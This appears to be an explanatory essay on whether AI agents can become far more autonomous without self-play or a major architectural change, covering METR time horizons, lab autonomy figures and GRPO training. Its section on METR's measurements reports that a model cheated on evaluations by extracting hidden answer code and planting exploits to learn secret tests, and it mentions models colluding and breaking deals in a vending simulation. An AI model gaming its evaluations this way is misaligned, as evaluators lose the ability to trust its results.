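# Whether AI systems can become much more autonomous without self-play or a new architecture

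## What counts as more autonomy, self-play and a major architectural change?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, issuing a command, reading the result and then issuing the next command. By 2026 such agents were completing software tasks that take a skilled person many hours, and researchers disagree about how much more autonomous current methods can make them. Some expect more training of the current kind, longer inputs and better surrounding software to be enough. Others think progress will stall without either a model with a different basic design or self-play, the kind of training in which game programs learned chess and Go by playing against themselves. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because "autonomy", "self-play" and "new architecture" each have several meanings in the literature.

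### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Almost all current language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to draw on any earlier token in the text when computing the next one. The amount of text a model can take into account at once is its context window. Older language models used recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which read text in order and carried forward a fixed-size summary. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) credits the transformer's freer connections between tokens with a large gain in performance.

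Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, they feed the network a vast body of text and adjust the weights to make the actual next token more probable. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the steps behind high rewards more probable. Plaat and colleagues present this last stage mainly as a way of fitting answers to people's preferences. For agents, verifiable rewards matter more. These are computed by an automatic check, for instance by running a test suite on a program the model has written. An RL environment is the simulated setting, with its tasks, tools and scoring rule, and a rollout is one complete attempt at a task.

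A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed after training. The model can still pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, but this in-context learning doesn't change the weights. In Dwarkesh Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, compares what the weights hold to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the context window to working memory. By Patel's figures, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, has room in its weights for about 0.07 bits per training token, but uses about 320 kilobytes of temporary storage for each token in its context, roughly 35 million times as much. Storage is only a rough measure of knowledge, but the difference explains why so much of the debate about agents is about memory.

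A model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, makes it an agent. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had collected 211 definitions, settled on one in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". To fix a bug, for example, the model writes a request to open a file, and the harness opens it and adds the contents to the context. The model then writes a change and requests the tests, and the harness runs them and returns the failures. This repeats until a stopping condition is met. Earlier steps stay in the context and serve as short-term memory, and Willison thinks the most promising way to add long-term memory is through more tools. The goal can come from a person or from another model.

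Karpathy uses "agent" for something more capable, "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire". He expected it to take about a decade, because the systems of late 2025 lacked intelligence, used computers badly and could not retain what someone told them. Willison (2025) noted that agents in the sense of replacements for employees were not going to arrive in 2025, while agents in the narrow sense, such as coding agents that run tools in a loop, were already in use. OpenAI's description of a system that does work "independently on behalf of the user", which Willison also quotes, could fit either definition. Willison objects to the employee sense because a person can take responsibility for a mistake and software cannot. More capability would not remove that objection, but the objection leaves open how much of the work an agent can do. The narrow definition is the more useful starting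 point, with Karpathy's employee-like agent far along the scale of autonomy.

### Length, reliability and breadth

Autonomy here means how long, how reliably and over how wide a range of tasks an agent works without human help, which is different from how much it is permitted to do. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) treats autonomy as a product of configuration, so a system has more of it when its settings allow many steps from a single prompt. But anyone can easily apply those settings to an incompetent system. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, meaning independence from the user, from capability, meaning performance on benchmarks, but adds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

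Task length is usually measured by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Measuring how long the agent itself runs gives quite different figures. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Much of this reflects how people use the product, since newcomers tend to give the agent less latitude. A short turn is therefore weak evidence that the agent can't work for longer.

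Any statement about task length also needs a success rate. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) groups tasks by complexity $k$, roughly the number of component steps, and computes the share $SR(k)$ that an agent completes end to end at each level. It defines the agent's autonomy as the highest $k$ at which $SR(k)$ clears a threshold $H$. Raising $H$ from 50% to 99% may remove most of the same agent's measured autonomy.

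An average success rate does not distinguish steady agents from erratic ones. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times to see how steady the outcomes are. A task with success rate $p$ scores $(2p-1)^2$, the square of the gap between its success and failure rates, and the agent's consistency is the average score over all tasks. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task it solves half the time scores 0. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and always fails the rest therefore has a consistency of 1, while an agent with even odds on every task has a consistency of 0. Both have an average success rate of 50%, but only the first can be left unsupervised on the tasks it solves.

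They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task, on a customer-service benchmark and a general-assistant benchmark. Their overall score averages consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, and how well a model's stated confidence predicts its success. Over 24 months, accuracy rose a great deal, but that score improved moderately on customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. Recent models do state their confidence more accurately and break fewer rules. Each benchmark was run with only one harness, so a harness that checks and retries its work might give different results. Their practical point still holds that an agent that succeeds nine times in ten and fails unpredictably on the tenth can be a good assistant when someone reviews its output, and still be unacceptable working alone.

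Breadth covers the kinds of work an agent can do and how far it can turn a loose aim into subgoals of its own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these generality and goal complexity in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), and list them alongside autonomy and efficacy. A survey of chemistry agents, *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), offers a way to rank goal complexity by the outermost feedback loop that the agent reliably closes without a mandatory human step. An agent that designs a laboratory experiment, runs it and adjusts to the measurements closes a wide loop, and one that also picks which questions deserve an experiment closes a wider one.

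A system can improve on one of these without improving on another. Fixing a bug, for example, comes with a stated goal and a test that shows when the work is finished. Someone running a small business for a year has to set their own subgoals, wait weeks to see the financial results, and keep losing money from early mistakes in pricing or staffing. Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, gives an agent a vending-machine business for a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, and the top models earn a small fraction of that. A later version has the models compete, so its results are not comparable with that estimate. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026)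 reports that Claude Opus 5 led that version with an average balance of $11,182.

Length is part of the difficulty. In a talk at *AI Engineer World's Fair 2026*, Andon Labs' co-founder Petersson (2026) put the simulation at about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on his slide, including coding benchmarks. If every turn carried an independent 0.1% chance of a fatal error, 84% of 175-turn runs would survive, but only 14% of 2,000-turn runs would. Real errors aren't independent, and they aren't always fatal because agents catch some of them, but a small defect that barely affects a bug fix can ruin a year of trading.

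Andon Labs has also had an agent run a real shop. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, describes how the lab gave an agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a three-year lease in San Francisco, $100,000 and the instruction to make a profit. Luna chose the brand and stock, set the prices and hired staff, so its work had a lot of breadth. It also wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of it while one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts, until people at the lab told it to search its memory for its own rules. By August 2026 the shop had made sales but no profit. This is only one shop, and the model running it was not the strongest of its year, so the case cannot settle what agents can do. It does show an agent that sets its own subgoals but fails to keep track of them over months.

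### Self-play, strictly and broadly

In the strict sense, self-play means training a model against copies of itself. *SPADE* (2026) traces its history from TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program, to OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which played chess and Go. Self-play is attractive because the opponent improves whenever the learner does, so nobody has to keep designing harder exercises.

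Most work done in language has no opponent and no final score, so language-model researchers have extended the term "self-play" to cover a model that sets its own tasks. *Search Self-play* (2025) describes one model in several roles, and *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a challenger that generates a curriculum for a solver. The roles are commonly called proposer (or challenger) and solver. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba et al., 2025) gives an algorithm in which a single set of weights first poses $N$ queries and then writes $G$ answers to each. The training loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sol}} + \alpha_{\text{Ch}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{Ch}}$, where $\alpha_{\text{Ch}}$ sets the weight of the challenger's objective, and one update improves both roles. To avoid rewarding the proposer for trivial or impossible questions, some designs reward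 it for problems that the solver solves only some of the time.

*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) includes both senses in its definition: copies of the agent "or co-evolving counterparts". *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) goes further and includes plain self-training, in which a model learns from answers it has labelled itself and needs no opponent or proposer. Defined that broadly, the term covers much of the training done on synthetic data. A better test is whether training gets harder as the learner improves because copies or roles of the same model supply the challenge. This test excludes a fixed model that writes ten thousand exercises for another model. *Search Self-play* makes a similar distinction when it sets aside methods that train only the solver and leave the proposer unchanged.

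Cooperative training is a borderline case of self-play. For example, a programmer and a reviewer might train together and share a reward when the program works. If both run on the same weights, copies of one model are interacting, which resembles self-play in the strict sense. But a better partner makes the task easier, not harder as a better opponent would, and the tasks still come from outside. Yu and colleagues count such role-sharing as self-play. It is clearer to call it multi-agent training and reserve "self-play" for cases where the agents also oppose each other or set each other's tasks.

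### Minor and major architectural changes

A change to a model's architecture is minor if it lets the model do much the same computation more efficiently, and major if it alters what the model can compute or retain. Sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens, is minor. A mixture of experts is also minor. A router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, so the model can have more weights without a matching rise in compute. A longer context window is usually minor too.

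Updating a model's weights during use would be a major change, because the model could then retain what it learned from a text after that text has left its context. This is continual learning in the strict sense. Adding a recurrent hidden state, an internal summary that the network rewrites as it goes, would be another major change. A third proposal is to make the planner a separate component. A world model predicts the result of each possible action, and the planner searches those predictions before the agent acts.

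The line between major and minor architectural changes is arbitrary in places. A context window that could hold a year of a shop's records would change what the agent retains at least as much as a modest hidden state would, though engineers would call it the same model with more room. Recurrence is older than the transformer, so "major" cannot mean "new", and a developer might add recurrent layers mostly to save money. A harness can store notes and load them later, which gives the model lasting memory of a sort without changing its design. A transformer can also do some of a planner's work in text by writing out several plans and comparing them. The distinction is clearest for mechanisms inside the model, but even there a hybrid may need to be judged individually.

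### Necessary, sufficient or faster

People who say that agents "need" self-play or a new architecture may mean that autonomy will stop growing without it, that adding it would be enough to make agents much more autonomous, or that agents would reach the same level of autonomy sooner with it. Different evidence is relevant to each claim.

Kuba and colleagues argue that self-play is necessary because the complexity and limited number of human-provided queries restrict what models can learn. If they are right, harder tasks must come from somewhere other than people writing prompts, but not necessarily from self-play. Existing software projects, simulated workplaces or a fixed model that writes exercises can also supply them. Showing that self-play is necessary would require evidence that progress levels off despite a good supply of tasks from such sources.

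The claim that self-play is sufficient is much bolder, and it appeals mostly because self-play produced superhuman play in board games without human examples. Karpathy's experience is evidence against assuming that the same method will work everywhere. He calls the field's years of reinforcement learning on games a misstep, and recalls that his own early project at OpenAI, an agent that operated web pages by keyboard and mouse, hardly ever earned a reward to learn from. Such agents became workable once developers trained them on top of a language model. He is criticizing learning from scratch, so self-play could still work after pretraining. Yu and colleagues find that most studies of self-play after pretraining are in areas where answers can be checked automatically, such as code and mathematics. In one experiment they report, the average score of a mathematics model with seven billion weights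 rose from 45.3 to 50.6 within three rounds, and further rounds added little or did harm. But that experiment used self-training, with the model's own labels as the answers, so it is poor evidence about self-play in which a proposer keeps finding harder problems.

The claim about speed is the easiest to support, but it is also easily confused with the others. When a self-play method beats ordinary reinforcement learning with the same resources, the result shows that self-play reaches that score more efficiently. The ordinary method might still reach it with more computing or more tasks. Yu and colleagues are most persuasive when they make this modest claim, writing that self-play could reduce the dependence on costly human-curated data.

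The version of the question most worth testing is whether autonomy can grow several-fold beyond that of late-2026 systems without self-play (in either sense) or a major architectural change. More reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, longer contexts, better harnesses and minor changes to the model are all allowed. For length, "several-fold" means tasks several times as long at the same success rate. For reliability, it means several times fewer failures on the same tasks. Breadth has no agreed unit, so it has to be judged from cases such as the shop. If autonomy can grow this much, neither self-play nor a major architectural change is necessary within that range, but this wouldn't show whether the same methods can reach the level of Karpathy's employee or whether self-play would have been quicker. The test is hard to apply because leading developers publish only part of how they train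 their models, and some of today's agents may already have been trained partly with a proposer and a solver.

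## How much more autonomous have AI systems become, and what changed in them?

Agents have become far more autonomous since 2023 on software tasks with a clear finish. The main evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its time horizon for the leading model, measured by how long tasks take skilled humans, rose from under four minutes in 2023 to about twelve hours in early 2026. Records that AI companies keep of their own research measure something different. They also show growth, but the tasks in them that agents finish unaided about half the time take a person only a few hours.

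### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure how long each task takes people, METR first hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish it as fast as they can, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. From January to November 2026, METR's task suite had 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They ranged in length from a second to more than twenty hours, and a program could check whether each attempt succeeded. METR then runs each agent on each task several times.

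To turn the results into one number, METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's successes. METR (2026) gives the formula for the chance $p$ that a model completes a task of length $t$:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

METR fits $h$ and $\beta$ to the observed successes. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With $\beta = 1$ and a horizon of two hours, a model would complete two thirds of one-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and one third of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be thirty minutes. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, and computes a confidence interval by refitting the curve on resampled families, tasks and attempts.

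METR (2026) describes the time horizon as an amount of serial human labour. It lists as a common misreading of its chart the idea that an agent with a twelve-hour horizon works for twelve hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task, since a thousand people could share them out. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone who already knew the code might need much less than two hours for a two-hour task. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean even odds on each one. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

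### From GPT-4 to the edge of the test

The first five rows below come from the table that METR (2026) published in January with its enlarged task suite. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from METR's later analysis, and its interval from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The last row follows Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
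|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
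| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The January figures for recent models are somewhat too high. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized large values of $\beta$. This flattened every curve, and for a strong model a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is small compared with the overall rise. Even measured from the top of GPT-4's interval to the bottom of Claude Opus 4.5's, the horizon grew about 25-fold in under three years.

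The horizon's growth rate is less certain. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On the enlarged suite, METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over a year, these rates would multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17, respectively.

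Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the older task suite. Changing the tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made progress between them look faster. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure but none for the 89-day figure. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates a doubling time of about 135 days during 2025. A doubling time of roughly four months is easier to defend than one of three months.

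METR warned that this suite could not give reliable values above 16 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took a person that long, and none took more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it calculates that one in five of its estimated lengths is off by more than a factor of four. The highest values from the suite therefore depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. For instance, if Claude Opus 4.6 had solved every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from twelve hours to nine, because the fitted curve would have been steeper without failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the public tasks would have lowered the twelve-hour estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of machine-learning tasks.

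Cheating has since become a bigger problem than curve fitting. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer, and in others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

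- Counting those attempts as failures, its usual rule, gives 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

METR considers none of the three measurements robust. The lowest is closest to what autonomy means here, because a user still has to do the work if the model cheats. But it could understate the model's skill, since a model that cheated on a task might have completed it honestly under stricter instructions. METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

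In November 2026 METR replaced the suite with one that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results and describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is 3.6 months. Those figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier series, since going from twelve hours in February to about forty in September is a little under two doublings in seven months.

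Models did worse on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that models were asked to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The length of tasks that models can complete has grown most where a program can check the answer, so this growth is weaker evidence of autonomy across a broad range of tasks.

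### Autonomy inside the laboratories

AI companies now publish figures on how their own researchers use agents. This work is closer to real employment than a benchmark is, though the companies choose what to count and release. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. But Gear Live (2026) reports that a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Those successes show that the agents are useful, but not that they could have finished the tasks alone.

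That announcement also gave a figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for each day an OpenAI researcher works, which measures how long the agents run. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that it adds up the hours of all the agents a researcher has running, including those started by other agents. Fortune (2026) described the figure as more than three days of research output, but it would rise even if the agents achieved nothing.

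OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), is more useful because it estimates how often agents succeed by themselves. Between March and October, their unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also gives a rate of 29% for building the environments used to train and test models. It reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder work, the rise in success understates the improvement.

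On these figures, OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on research tasks of somewhat over two hours, while the best models do so on tasks of about a week in METR's new suite. The technology writer Ramez Naam finds a similar gap at 80% reliability in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts that horizon at about 16 minutes in OpenAI's research and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. His OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

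Some of the gap arises because METR times newcomers. A specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast, so a ten-hour task on METR's scale could take one hour at OpenAI. That would explain about a factor of ten and leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Real assignments are also messier, and METR found that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. Naam is right that a benchmark horizon does not show how long a job a company could hand over, but the benchmark can still be a fair record of improvement on well-specified work.

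Naam also argues that the real figures are growing much more slowly than forecasts assumed. He read OpenAI's first set of numbers, which ended in July, as flat at 80% reliability, and he finds slow growth in the longer November series. A rough calculation suggests why the choice of success rate matters so much. If each of OpenAI's two bands stands for a single task length at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. The 80% values lie far outside the bands and are only indicative, but they fit a pattern in which agents at OpenAI take on longer jobs while still failing a steady share of short ones. An unclear request or a broken tool can make a ten-minute job fail as easily as a long one.

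Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. It reported in September 2026 that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the measure doesn't show how long the tasks were or how often Claude failed. In an outside check in November, METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up, according to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up.

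Readers cannot settle that dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Faster research is also only indirect evidence of autonomy, because a tool can make every researcher twice as productive while people still make all the decisions. iXBT reports that OpenAI's staff still credit humans with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

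### What changed in the models

OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of its base models (the models as they stand after pretraining), which helps to separate the possible causes. Log-perplexity is the average surprise at the next token in text the model has not seen, so a lower value means better prediction. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Within that period, METR's horizon grew about sixty-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If OpenAI's figures are sound, most of the growth in its models' horizon up to late 2025 came from what happened after pretraining, including the shift to reasoning models, which RL trains to work through a problem in text before answering.

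Partway through the series, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which affects the scores. The forecaster Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is a measurement artefact. The base models have improved considerably since GPT-5.3, so gains during 2026 probably reflect both pretraining and later training.

Uneven progress across subjects also points to RL. Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check an answer. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempted without external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Practice on checkable tasks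 could plausibly teach these skills. But Greenblatt observed that developers had scaled up RL a great deal by August 2025 and progress had quickened without any very large jump, which limits how much to credit to any single change.

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, describe their training in much more detail. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training that started from a mixture-of-experts transformer with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek first fine-tuned it on a small set of worked examples, then ran RL on mathematics, code and other problems with checkable answers. It fine-tuned the model again on about 800,000 examples and finished with a broader round of RL, using no self-play at any of these stages. DeepSeek also tried a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's but dropped it, because text has far more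 possible continuations than a board game has moves, and the team could not train a model to evaluate partial answers well enough.

Later recipes add practice at using tools. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes another mixture-of-experts transformer, with about a trillion weights. Its developers generated large numbers of simulated tool-use tasks, then ran RL with automatic checks where these existed and had the model judge its own answers against written criteria where they didn't. The model's judgments only score answers and do not set harder tasks, so this falls outside self-play as defined here. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced sparse attention, a minor architectural change, and trained on more than 1,800 generated environments. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) comes closest to multi-agent training. It uses RL to train one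 model to divide work among helpers, whose weights stay frozen.

The closed laboratories say much less about how they built their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but does not describe the methods. OpenAI also updated its Codex harness at the launch, so its claim that computer tasks finish 1.9 times as fast reflects both the new model and the new software. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) names a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer and reinforcement learning with both automatic checks and rewards from a judging model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) mentions training on human feedback and on feedback guided by written principles, but does not describe the architecture.

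The open recipes show that developers can build capable agents from slightly modified transformers, generated tasks and RL, without self-play in either sense. Their reports are detailed enough that omitting a large self-play stage would be odd. We can't make the same inference about closed models, because their developers may keep such a method secret. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which would include a self-play method that worked well. Since closed models have the longest measured horizons, nobody outside those companies can say whether self-play contributed to them.

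Architecture, data, RL and harnesses all changed over the same years, so even a complete record of the changes is not enough to determine how much each one added. A change that was unnecessary for reaching twelve hours could also become necessary later. So far, developers have mostly been able to find or generate tasks that were hard enough to learn from and short enough to check. A project of several months gives far fewer chances to practise, and its result may depend on judgements that no test suite can score. Past progress involved little training on such projects, so it is weak evidence about whether the same methods will work for them.

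## How does reinforcement learning on checkable tasks lengthen an agent's work?

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks lets an agent complete longer tasks mainly by making it less likely to fail at each step. Under simple assumptions, an agent that makes mistakes a tenth as often can complete tasks ten times as long. Real agents don't quite meet those assumptions, because they repair some of their mistakes and fail certain tasks every time.

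### One training step

DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and developers of many later open models have used it or a close variant. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, set out the equations. The model first makes several separate attempts at the same task, and an automatic check gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better that attempt did than the rest of its group:

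$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Training then adjusts the weights to make tokens more probable if they come from attempts with a positive advantage and less probable if the advantage is negative.

Suppose two of eight attempts to fix a bug pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each attempt's reward with the prediction. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

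Eight attempts are a small sample, so the algorithm limits how far one batch can move the model. For each token it computes a ratio $\rho$, the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. The update maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

averaged over tokens and attempts. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a common choice, a token from a successful attempt that had a probability of 10% gets no further push once it reaches 12%. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

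Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an agent breaks a file, then restores it and passes the tests, training reinforces both the mistake and the repair. Training comes to favor the repair only over many attempts, because mistakes are more common in failed ones. Longer tasks require more attempts, since a single reward covers thousands of actions. GRPO also averages over the tokens within each attempt before averaging across attempts, so a token in a 10,000-token attempt counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token attempt. A variant called DAPO removes this imbalance by averaging over all the tokens in the group at once.

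The choice of tasks matters at least as much as these details. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For a task that the model solves 1% of the time, the probability of this is $0.99^8$, or about 92%. The model would need about 13 groups, or 104 attempts, to get one that contains a success. A task it solves 99% of the time is just as uninformative, while fewer than 1% of groups are wasted on a task it solves half the time. Developers therefore have to keep replacing tasks as the model improves. Li and colleagues' main argument against fixed datasets is that they are too hard for the model at first and too easy later. DAPO handles part of the problem by discarding groups with identical results and sampling other tasks, but it can't supply harder tasks when the existing ones run out.

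### From fewer errors to longer tasks

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$ independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of completing it is $p^n$. Setting this equal to a required success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the longest task the agent completes at that rate:

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
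|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

When errors are rare, halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task an agent can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a score on single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long. By the same formula, METR's time horizon can keep doubling steadily with smaller and smaller gains in accuracy per step.

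The formula also suggests how GRPO could train an agent for tasks it almost always fails, by starting with shorter ones. An agent with 90% success per step completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, which is too rarely to learn from. It completes a 20-step task about 12% of the time, which is often enough. If practice on 20-step tasks raised its success per step to 98%, it would complete the 100-step tasks about 13% of the time, and training could move on to those.

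This works only if reliability learned on short tasks carries over to long ones. A 100-step task may well include kinds of steps that never occur in a 20-step task, such as deciding whether an approach chosen hours earlier was a mistake.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's results without having to define a step. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Its success rate then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive sample decays:

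$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

The 50% time horizon $T_{50}$ is the agent's half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The half-life model predicts that the 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5$, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, and that the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, METR reported an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord thought that this ratio of 0.25 was close enough to the prediction, given the noise.

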